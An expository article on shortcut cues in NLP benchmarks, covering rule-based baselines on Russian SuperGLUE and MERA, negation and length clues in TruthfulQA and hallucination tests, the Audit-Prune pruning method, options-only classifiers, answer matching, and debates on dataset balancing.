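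The small test set makes other comparisons doubtful too. Guessing labels at random, in the same proportions as in the training and validation data, should score about 51% on these items, but the one random submission scored 59.7%, more than two standard errors higher.

### From similar scores to similar methods

Iazykova and colleagues think it likely that much of the best models' performance on the leaderboard comes from shallow cues, though not necessarily the ones they found by hand. They give three reasons: earlier studies had found such behaviour in English, neural networks are good at picking up any regularity that helps in training, and many models scored little better than the rules, or worse. They admit that they "do not have direct proofs" for the Russian tasks, and appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation.

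The third reason is the weakest. A model that had learned the TERRa rules should score about as well as the rules do, or better. RuGPT3Small scored 48.8%, six points below the rules, so it evidently hadn't learned them. Its low score is better evidence that it learned almost nothing about the task than that it used shortcuts.

High scores call for a different check. Suppose the rules are right on a share r of the items and a model on a larger share A. At most, the model's correct answers include all the items that the rules get right. The rest of its correct answers, a share A − r of all items, must then be items that the rules miss. Since the rules miss a share 1 − r, the model is right on at least

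(A − r) / (1 − r)

of them. The table applies this bound to the best accuracy on each task in 2021.

| Task | Rules | Best model | Least share of the rules' errors that the model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARus | 47.8% | 90.8% | 82% |
| DaNetQA | 64.2% | 91.7% | 77% |
| TERRa | 54.9% | 87.1% | 71% |
| RUSSE | 59.5% | 72.9% | 33% |
| RCB | 43.8% | 54.6% | 19% |
| RWSD | 66.9% | 66.9% | 0% |

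On TERRa, the best model was right on at least 71% of the pairs that the rules got wrong, so it cannot have been merely applying these rules. On RWSD, the lower bound on this share is 0%, and the tied models probably got all the items wrong that the rules did. On RUSSE, FRED-T5-XL later scored 81.7%, which raised the lower bound to 55%.

A low bound doesn't mean that a model relies on the rules, because the same two scores can come from very different sets of correct answers. Out of 100 RUSSE pairs, the rules get about 60 right and the best model about 73. The model's 73 could include all 60 pairs that the rules get right, plus 13 of the 40 they miss. The rules would then also miss every pair the model misses, as one would expect if the model used the same cues. But the 73 could instead include all 40 pairs that the rules miss, plus 33 of the 60 they get right, in which case the model and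 the rules would never fail on the same pair.

A high bound doesn't prove that a model understands the text, because the model may have learned stronger shortcuts than the ones people wrote down. On SNLI, predicting from ten informative words barely beat the majority baseline, but a classifier that combined many weak clues did far better. If a similar classifier could score 75% on TERRa without seeing the premise, the bound would fall from 71% to 48%. A bound calculated from eight hand-written rules shows only that those rules don't fully explain the model's score.

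### Comparing answers item by item

Iazykova and colleagues suggest studying how closely the models' predictions match those of the rules. This needs each system's answer to every item instead of its total score. On a test with two labels, two programs agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the successes of the rules and the best model on TERRa were unrelated, they would agree on

0.871 × 0.549 + 0.129 × 0.451 = 0.536,

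or about 54% of the pairs. Given their accuracies, agreement can be anywhere between 42% and 68%. A figure near 68% would mean that the model fails almost only where the rules fail.

The calculation doesn't require the hidden labels, so the maintainers could run it on stored submissions. Other researchers can use the validation sets. The TERRa set has only 307 pairs, but that is enough to distinguish 54% from 68%, since the standard error is under three points. The RUSSE set has 8,508 pairs, enough to detect much smaller differences.

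Agreement could also arise because the pairs on which the rules fail may be harder, so that even a model that understands the text would fail on them more often. To find out whether a model relies on the cue instead, a researcher has to change the cue and keep the correct answer. For example, two of the TERRa rules use the length of the premise. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a short premise doesn't change the correct label, so a model that switches to "entailed" is probably reacting to length. Iazykova and colleagues also call for a Russian counterpart of HANS, which would test this kind of reliance on a larger scale.

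### What version 1.1 repaired

*Russian SuperGLUE 1.1* lists problems the maintainers had already found: leaked data, the distribution of labels in the test sets, and reading tasks that were small and had many typos. For version 1.1 they revised four of the nine datasets. They built new test sets for RUSSE and DaNetQA, doubled the size of RuCoS's validation and test sets, and added more than 300 training samples to MuSeRC.

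The change to DaNetQA shows how much label distribution can affect scores. In the old version, 80% of the answers were "yes", so a program could score about 80% by always answering "yes", and models scored about the same. After the maintainers enlarged the dataset and balanced the validation and test sets, no model in their published table scored above 65.7%, while people scored about 91%. Golden Transformer, which is not in that table, later reached 91.7%.

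Iazykova and colleagues tested their rules on version 1.1, which already included these repairs, so the repairs do not rebut their findings. The revision also did not change TERRa, RCB, PARus, LiDiRus or RWSD, and RWSD remained imbalanced.

Iazykova and colleagues recommend making answers harder to guess from the label distribution, making the datasets more varied, and publishing official scores for constant and random answers. For the first, they estimate that random guessing averages 0.538 on the six tasks scored by accuracy, compared with 0.472 if the labels were perfectly balanced. The 0.538 figure doesn't match their own results, in which weighted guessing averages 0.497 and always choosing the majority label averages 0.542. Choosing the majority label gains about seven points from the imbalance, and more than half of that gain comes from RWSD and RUSSE.

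The maintainers' leaderboard table ranks the rules eighth, just above RuGPT3Medium, with weighted guessing and the majority label at the bottom. Readers could therefore see that six models had only tied with a constant answer on RWSD. The maintainers also describe how the record rose by about 15 points soon afterwards through what they call "simplistic ML-hackathon methods": combining models, using machine translation and training another classifier to weight the models on each task.

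### MERA

By 2023 FRED-T5-XL had raised the best average reported by Zmitrovich and colleagues to 0.752, less than six points below the human score. In *MERA*, Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues (2024) presented a 21-task successor to Russian SuperGLUE. They argued that models were outperforming the average person on more and more of the old tasks, and that the old benchmark did not cover newer abilities such as writing code. They gave models instructions and sometimes a few examples instead of training them on each task, and kept the answers to the scored tests private.

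MERA reused PARus, RCB and RWSD, but not TERRa or RUSSE. For RCB, Fenogenova and colleagues removed faulty items and added new ones to balance entailment and contradiction. These changes made constant answers easy to recognise. Seven of the 19 models they tested scored 33.3% accuracy and 0.167 F1, the scores a program would get by always giving the same label if each label made up a third of the test. In the old version, a constant answer had beaten most models on accuracy.

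These constants came from the models themselves, since Fenogenova and colleagues ran all 19. On RCB, no model had a higher F1 than random guessing, which scored 0.360. On RWSD, which now had 260 test items, the models scored between 48.1% and 52.3%, below the apparent two-thirds accuracy of 2021. People scored 83.8%.

Two years later, a language model did far better. MERA's *Claude-Opus-4.6* (2026) reports an Anthropic model's results from April 2026, and MERA's *Human Benchmark* (2023) reports human results.

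| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | People |
|---|---|---|
| RWSD | 93.1% | 83.5% |
| PARus | 93.4% | 98.2% |
| RCB (two measures) | 0.632 and 0.623 | 0.565 and 0.587 |
| MERA overall | 0.862 | 0.852 |

Neither a constant answer nor any rule that Iazykova and colleagues tried comes close to 93% on RWSD. Memorisation is harder to rule out, because the items are translations of English ones that have long been public. The Russian test labels are private, so a model cannot learn them directly, but Fenogenova and colleagues acknowledge that indirect leaks remain possible. Both people and the model score low on RCB, which fits the earlier evidence that its labels are hard to predict from the text.

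*Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) adds 18 tasks with images, sound and video to MERA. In September 2026 the AI Alliance (2026), which leads the project, launched MERA Text 2.0 because the strongest models had reached or passed human scores on several of the older tests and had become hard to tell apart. It has 12 new private tests in four categories. One covers words that can have opposite meanings depending on context, and another covers ambiguous references, so the benchmark tests the abilities behind RUSSE and RWSD in a new form.

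Keeping the test items private makes them harder to memorise, but it also prevents outsiders from searching them for surface rules. Iazykova and colleagues could find such rules because the training and validation sets were public.

The new leaderboard also reports each category separately and combines the tests within a category by their geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.62, so a system can no longer fully make up for one weak test with strong results on others. This method would have given Golden Transformer a total of zero on the nine tasks of 2021 because of its LiDiRus score. But every system that always answered "false" on RWSD would still have received 0.669 for that task, since a geometric mean does not subtract the score that a constant answer gets.

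## Finding and removing length and negation clues in current question-answering tests

Iazykova and colleagues had to look for new regularities in every dataset. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) instead applied the same six surface features to 14 tests and wrote a program that removes the items most responsible for a clue. Their main case is TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions.

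### From several options to two

One TruthfulQA question asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The true answer is that they pass through your digestive system, and a false one is that watermelons grow in your stomach. In the original multiple-choice version, each question had one correct option and four or five incorrect ones, many of which were paraphrases of each other. Since only one option could be correct, a program could discard options that meant the same thing, or pick the one unlike the rest. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) calculated that simple rules of this kind could score 79.6% without seeing the question.

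In response, Lin, Chua and Evans released a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question (*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, 2025). Where possible, they chose incorrect answers that resembled the correct ones in format and length. They also argued that models had not exploited the old version's clues much, because nearly all models scored higher on the new version. This argument is fairly weak. Guessing is right about 20% of the time with five options and 50% with two, so a model that made some use of the old clues could still score higher on the new version.

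### Six features of the answer

The two-choice version has 790 questions and therefore 1,580 answers. For each answer, Namjoo and colleagues calculated:

- whether it opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negation words it contains
- what share of its words are hedges, such as "may" or "probably"
- how many words it has
- the average length of its words
- its type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

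They entered these features into a logistic regression, a classifier that converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability that the answer is true. To test it on answers it had not seen, they divided the questions into five parts, keeping both answers to each question in the same part. They then trained the classifier on four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used for testing.

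The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows the results when Namjoo and colleagues left out some of the features.

| Left out | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| Negation count | 62.5% | 0.641 |
| Opening negation | 68.9% | 0.714 |
| Both negation features | 58.2% | 0.592 |
| Hedging | 68.0% | 0.707 |
| Word count | 68.4% | 0.709 |
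| Average word length | 68.8% | 0.690 |
| Type-token ratio | 68.9% | 0.718 |

Negation is by far the strongest clue. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones open with a negation. Leaving out the opening-negation feature alone changes little because the negation count also includes the opening word. Length is a much weaker clue, since true answers average 9.4 words and false ones 8.6. Lin and colleagues therefore largely succeeded in matching the lengths.

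A single word can help predict whether an answer is true. "No" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, so a rule that labels these 244 answers "true" is right for 80% of them. If the rule labels all other answers "false", it raises overall accuracy from 50% to 59.2%. "Nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones, and would add 3.9 points if used alone.

The project page also notes that the classifier, at 68.9%, scores higher than 16 of the 18 models on a public TruthfulQA leaderboard. We can learn little about current models from this comparison, because the classifier judges single answers while the models answer questions, and the leaderboard's best entry in May 2026 was a small model, Granite 3.3 8B, at 66.9%. Lin and colleagues had already estimated in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to human performance on the two-choice version.

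### Comparing datasets by AUC

AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen true answer a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Because it always compares one answer of each kind, it doesn't depend on how common each kind is, whereas accuracy does. In OpenBookQA, a science test, each question has one right option and three wrong ones, so a program that labels every option "false" is right 75% of the time. The six-feature classifier's accuracy was also 75.0%. Its AUC was 0.542, so the features contain a little information, but not enough to improve on the accuracy of labeling every option "false".

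| Dataset | Text the classifier saw | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | answers | 94.4% | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | answers | 74.2% | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | answers | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | hypotheses | 62.2% | 0.641 |
| SNLI | hypotheses | 55.8% | 0.591 |
| ANLI | hypotheses | 53.0% | 0.559 |
| OpenBookQA | options | 75.0% | 0.542 |
| BoolQ | questions | 61.8% | 0.525 |
| PIQA | options | 50.2% | 0.509 |
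| RTE | hypotheses | 48.7% | 0.500 |

A low AUC only means that these six features are uninformative. MultiNLI has a higher AUC than SNLI, although classifiers that use all the words of the hypothesis do much better on SNLI than on MultiNLI. This is probably because the features include the negations typical of MultiNLI contradictions but not words such as "sleeping". Judging by the item counts, the audit also seems to have left out neutral hypotheses, whose greater length is one of SNLI's main clues. On RTE, the classifier was not given the premises, so it could not have detected the word overlap that the organisers of the 2005 challenge tried to suppress.

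HaluEval QA has the strongest clue. It tests whether a program can recognise hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. A language model wrote the false answers, which average 11.2 words. The true answers average 2.3 words and are seldom more than a name or short phrase. Without word count, average word length and type-token ratio, the AUC falls from 0.973 to 0.544. In January 2025, TurnTrout had already advised against using HaluEval. He calculated that a rule that labels answers of more than 27 characters "hallucinated" is right 93.3% of the time, while GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%.

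HaluBench, a later test, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 items and their labels from HaluEval QA. On these items, the classifier reaches an AUC of 0.971 using only the six features, without the question or the reference text. If it is also right on about 94% of them, a program that uses it there and guesses on the other 4,900 would score about 80% on HaluBench overall.

MedHallu pairs the conclusions of medical papers with false answers written by a language model. Length is only part of the problem, since word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710 and all six features together give 0.821.

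Length clues in training data can also mislead a model. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained a model on Urdu news in which fake articles were 3.4 times as long as real ones. The model then labeled 99.7% of a balanced second collection as fake.

### When a negation is part of the answer

TruthfulQA's questions are about misconceptions, so the right answer is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that in a general test of truthfulness, the wording of the answers should not reveal so much about which one is correct.

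Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to describe the problem. They ask two questions about a feature:

- *Necessity*: if an example has the feature and the label, how likely is the label to change when the feature is replaced?
- *Sufficiency*: if an example has neither, how likely is adding the feature to produce the label?

The director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, since replacing it doesn't change whether the review is positive, so a model should ignore it. "Not" has high necessity in many contradictions, so a model has to take it into account, but its sufficiency is low because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence.

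Negation in TruthfulQA is necessary in this sense, since deleting "not" from a true denial usually makes it false. But negation also correlates with truth because of how the questions were chosen. If the test included as many facts that people wrongly deny as falsehoods that they wrongly believe, denials would be wrong about as often as right. As it stands, a program that always prefers the denial does well without knowing the facts. Negation is therefore both meaningful and a shortcut, and training a model to ignore it would be the wrong remedy. Joshi and colleagues found that removing such features from a model's representations considerably reduced its accuracy.

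### Removing the pairs that reinforce the clues

Audit-Prune, a program by Namjoo and colleagues, changes the test instead of the model. It works on pairs of one true and one false answer, and requires a target AUC.

1. Train the six-feature classifier on all pairs and record the weight of each feature.
2. For each pair and feature, subtract the false answer's value from the true answer's. Divide the result by the feature's standard deviation, so that gaps in word count and in hedging are comparable.
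3. Score each pair with the formula below.
4. Remove the pair with the highest score, then retrain the classifier and recalculate the gaps and scores.
5. Repeat until the AUC is at or below the target.
6. Go through the removed pairs and put back any that do not push the AUC above the target. Repeat until no more can return.

pair score = sum of |weight| × |gap|, over the features whose gap has the same direction as the average gap in the dataset

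Suppose true answers tend to have more negations and more words, and these features have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In one pair, the true answer is two standard deviations higher on negations but one lower on word count. The pair scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the gap in word count adds nothing because it goes against the pattern. A pair that goes against the pattern on every feature scores zero. The program tends to keep such pairs, which offset the clues in the others.

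With a target AUC of 0.53, the program kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and put back. The AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528 and accuracy from 68.9% to 52.2%. The program had to retrain after each removal to reach the target. When Namjoo and colleagues calculated the scores only once and removed pairs in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. The figure of 0.528 may be slightly too low, because the program selected the pairs using the same measure.

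The smaller test also has a different mix of questions. All 37 categories still have at least one pair, but the program kept all 11 questions that depend on the speaker's location and only one of the ten about politics. It kept 22 of the 69 pairs about superstitions, myths and the paranormal, or 32%, compared with 60% of pairs overall. The right answer on these topics is likely to be a denial, so removing the clue also removed many of the misconceptions TruthfulQA was meant to test. Writing new questions with true affirmative answers would avoid this loss, but someone would have to check the answers.

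### Effects on rankings and on trained classifiers

Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open models on the full and the pruned test. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. Fifty random subsets of 476 pairs had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full test, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set. Pruning therefore changed the ranking little more than a random reduction would have. This doesn't show that the original scores were sound, because all the models' scores could fall without changing their order. The largest of the 14 models has 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the best current models.

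They also compared Audit-Prune with AFLite, an existing adversarial filtering method. AFLite uses a language model to convert each answer into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers (64 in this comparison) on random halves of the data and removes the pairs that they label correctly most often. The table compares sets of 476 pairs.

| Method | AUC of the six features | Ranking correlation |
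|---|---|---|
| Audit-Prune | 0.528 | 0.915 |
| AFLite | 0.603 | 0.951 |
| Random removal | 0.715 | 0.945 |

Audit-Prune was bound to do well in the first column, since it is designed to lower that figure. AFLite can remove clues that the six features miss, but it may also remove pairs that are easy because the language model knows the answer. A fairer test would use a classifier that neither method used.

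To test what classifiers learn from the full and pruned versions of TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 answer pairs with the usual clues reversed, then checked them with a second model and by hand. In one pair, the true answer says that healthy organs eliminate toxins without special diets, and the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". The six-feature classifier got every pair wrong. Namjoo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the representations of nine language models, using either version of TruthfulQA.

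| Language model | Full TruthfulQA | Pruned TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 73.3% |

The improvement was statistically significant for only these five models. None of the nine changed significantly on 131 ordinary question-answer pairs. The pruned data so made some classifiers less dependent on the clues, but two of the five still did no better than guessing on the reversed pairs.

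The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary text, because many of the false answers are oddly phrased. Joshi and colleagues found a similar problem with word overlap. RoBERTa-large was right on 56% of the non-entailed items in HANS, but on 94% of the non-entailed MultiNLI pairs whose premise contains more than 80% of the hypothesis's words. HANS contains sentence structures rare in MultiNLI, so reliance on overlap may explain only part of the model's low score on HANS.

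### Classifiers that see only the options

Six features cannot capture every difference between true and false answers. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, to choose the right answer from the options alone. Where a test had no separate training set, they trained the model on half of the test items and tested it on the other half.

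| Test | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two-choice | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (specialist questions) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag (filtered HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% |

Qwen3-4B's 83% on TruthfulQA partly reflects knowledge rather than shortcuts. A model that knows some biology can reject the claim that watermelons grow in your stomach without seeing the question. The six-feature classifier has no such knowledge, so its 68.9%, though lower, is clearer evidence of surface clues. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Qwen3-4B saw both options together, while the classifier judged each answer separately.

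MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options. Random guessing scores 10% instead of 25%, but the options-only score is slightly higher than on MMLU. Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models contain more clues, which fits the results on HaluEval and MedHallu.

Like a hypothesis-only score, an options-only score doesn't show that a model relies on the clues when it has the full input. Without training on the options, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given them alone.

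### Matching free answers

One remedy is answer matching, which removes the options. A model receives only the question and writes an answer. A second model then receives the question, this answer and the reference answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing.

Chandak and colleagues first tried this on difficult mathematics questions, for which a program can check answers reliably. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, reached 0.72 when judging answers without a reference. Multiple-choice results reached 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for questions they could not answer without the options.

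People graded the free answers to MMLU-Pro and to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent matchers agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. On the GPQA-Diamond questions suitable for free answers, scores fell by more than 20 points without the options, and some models changed rank. The best model tested reached 60%. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options.

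The method needs questions with a single correct answer, though that answer can be worded in different ways. More than half of the questions failed this requirement or were too vague without their options, and the rest leaned towards science and engineering. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving vague or multiple answers.

TruthfulQA was originally intended for free answers and has several reference answers per question, so matching is a natural fit. But matching would remove only the clues in the answer options. A model that denied every popular belief would still give many correct answers, because the questions are mostly about false beliefs.

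### Whether balancing can remove every shortcut

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should make one label more likely than another. By this strict standard, even "amazing" in a film review should not help predict the label, because the context can reverse its meaning.

They also explain why collecting more data does not help. Suppose that a word is equally common with two labels, but an annotator rejects a share r of the examples that combine it with the second label. For every example kept with the first label, 1 − r examples remain with the second, so the first label's share is

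1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 10%, the share is 52.6%, however many examples the annotator writes. With 100 occurrences of the word, this difference from 50% is only half a standard error, too small to notice. With 10,000, it is more than five standard errors. Larger datasets therefore make small biases easier to detect and easier for a model to learn.

One way to reduce such biases is to edit existing examples so that the label changes about half the time. Gardner and colleagues found that edited yes-or-no questions from BoolQ had few remaining word clues. Edited film reviews, in which every edit reversed the label, showed no clear improvement.

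Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words is not enough. They give an example with four training texts:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, but a program can memorise the four two-word phrases. It would then probably call "not very good" positive, because it has learned that "very good" is. Balancing the phrases as well would prevent this, but longer phrases could then become clues. Once even whole texts are equally common with each label, nothing is left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove the shortcuts but keep the useful information.

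They also describe a cycle in which developers filter a dataset, larger models soon solve it, and the developers filter again. One of their examples is HellaSwag, which was built with adversarial filtering. The first models scored 47% on it, but later ones reached 93%. Rising scores alone don't prove that models found subtler clues, since the models may also have become better at the task. The options-only results are stronger evidence of such clues. GoldenSwag is a version of HellaSwag that was filtered again to reduce its flaws, yet the trained classifier scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

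Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that some correlations are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume so. Balancing the training data would hide this pattern. The objection is weaker for a set used only for testing, such as the pruned TruthfulQA, because removing test items doesn't take away a model's general knowledge.

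The main reply to the case against balancing is that it can improve a test without making it perfect. Even Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can help models to generalise. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that Gardner and colleagues' standard is almost impossible to meet. In Eisenstein's small artificial grammar for restaurant reviews, every word is uninformative only if positive and negative reviews use negation exactly half the time and no food gets better reviews than another. He concludes that developers need to understand the task to decide which correlations are harmful. A link between "pizza" and positive reviews is a good candidate for removal, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change the reviewer's opinion and other reviewers may prefer sushi. A link between "delicious" and positive reviews is much less likely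 to fail in other sets of reviews.

Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather give models more varied contexts, such as negation and sarcasm, and let them decline to answer. They tested a RoBERTa model on a review whose writer says that, to their "great surprise", a film differed from what they had expected. The text doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant, but the model had to choose a label and answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky also suggest using a few examples instead of large training sets, so that models see fewer of the annotators' habits. This would not remove clues that models had already learned from their general training text.
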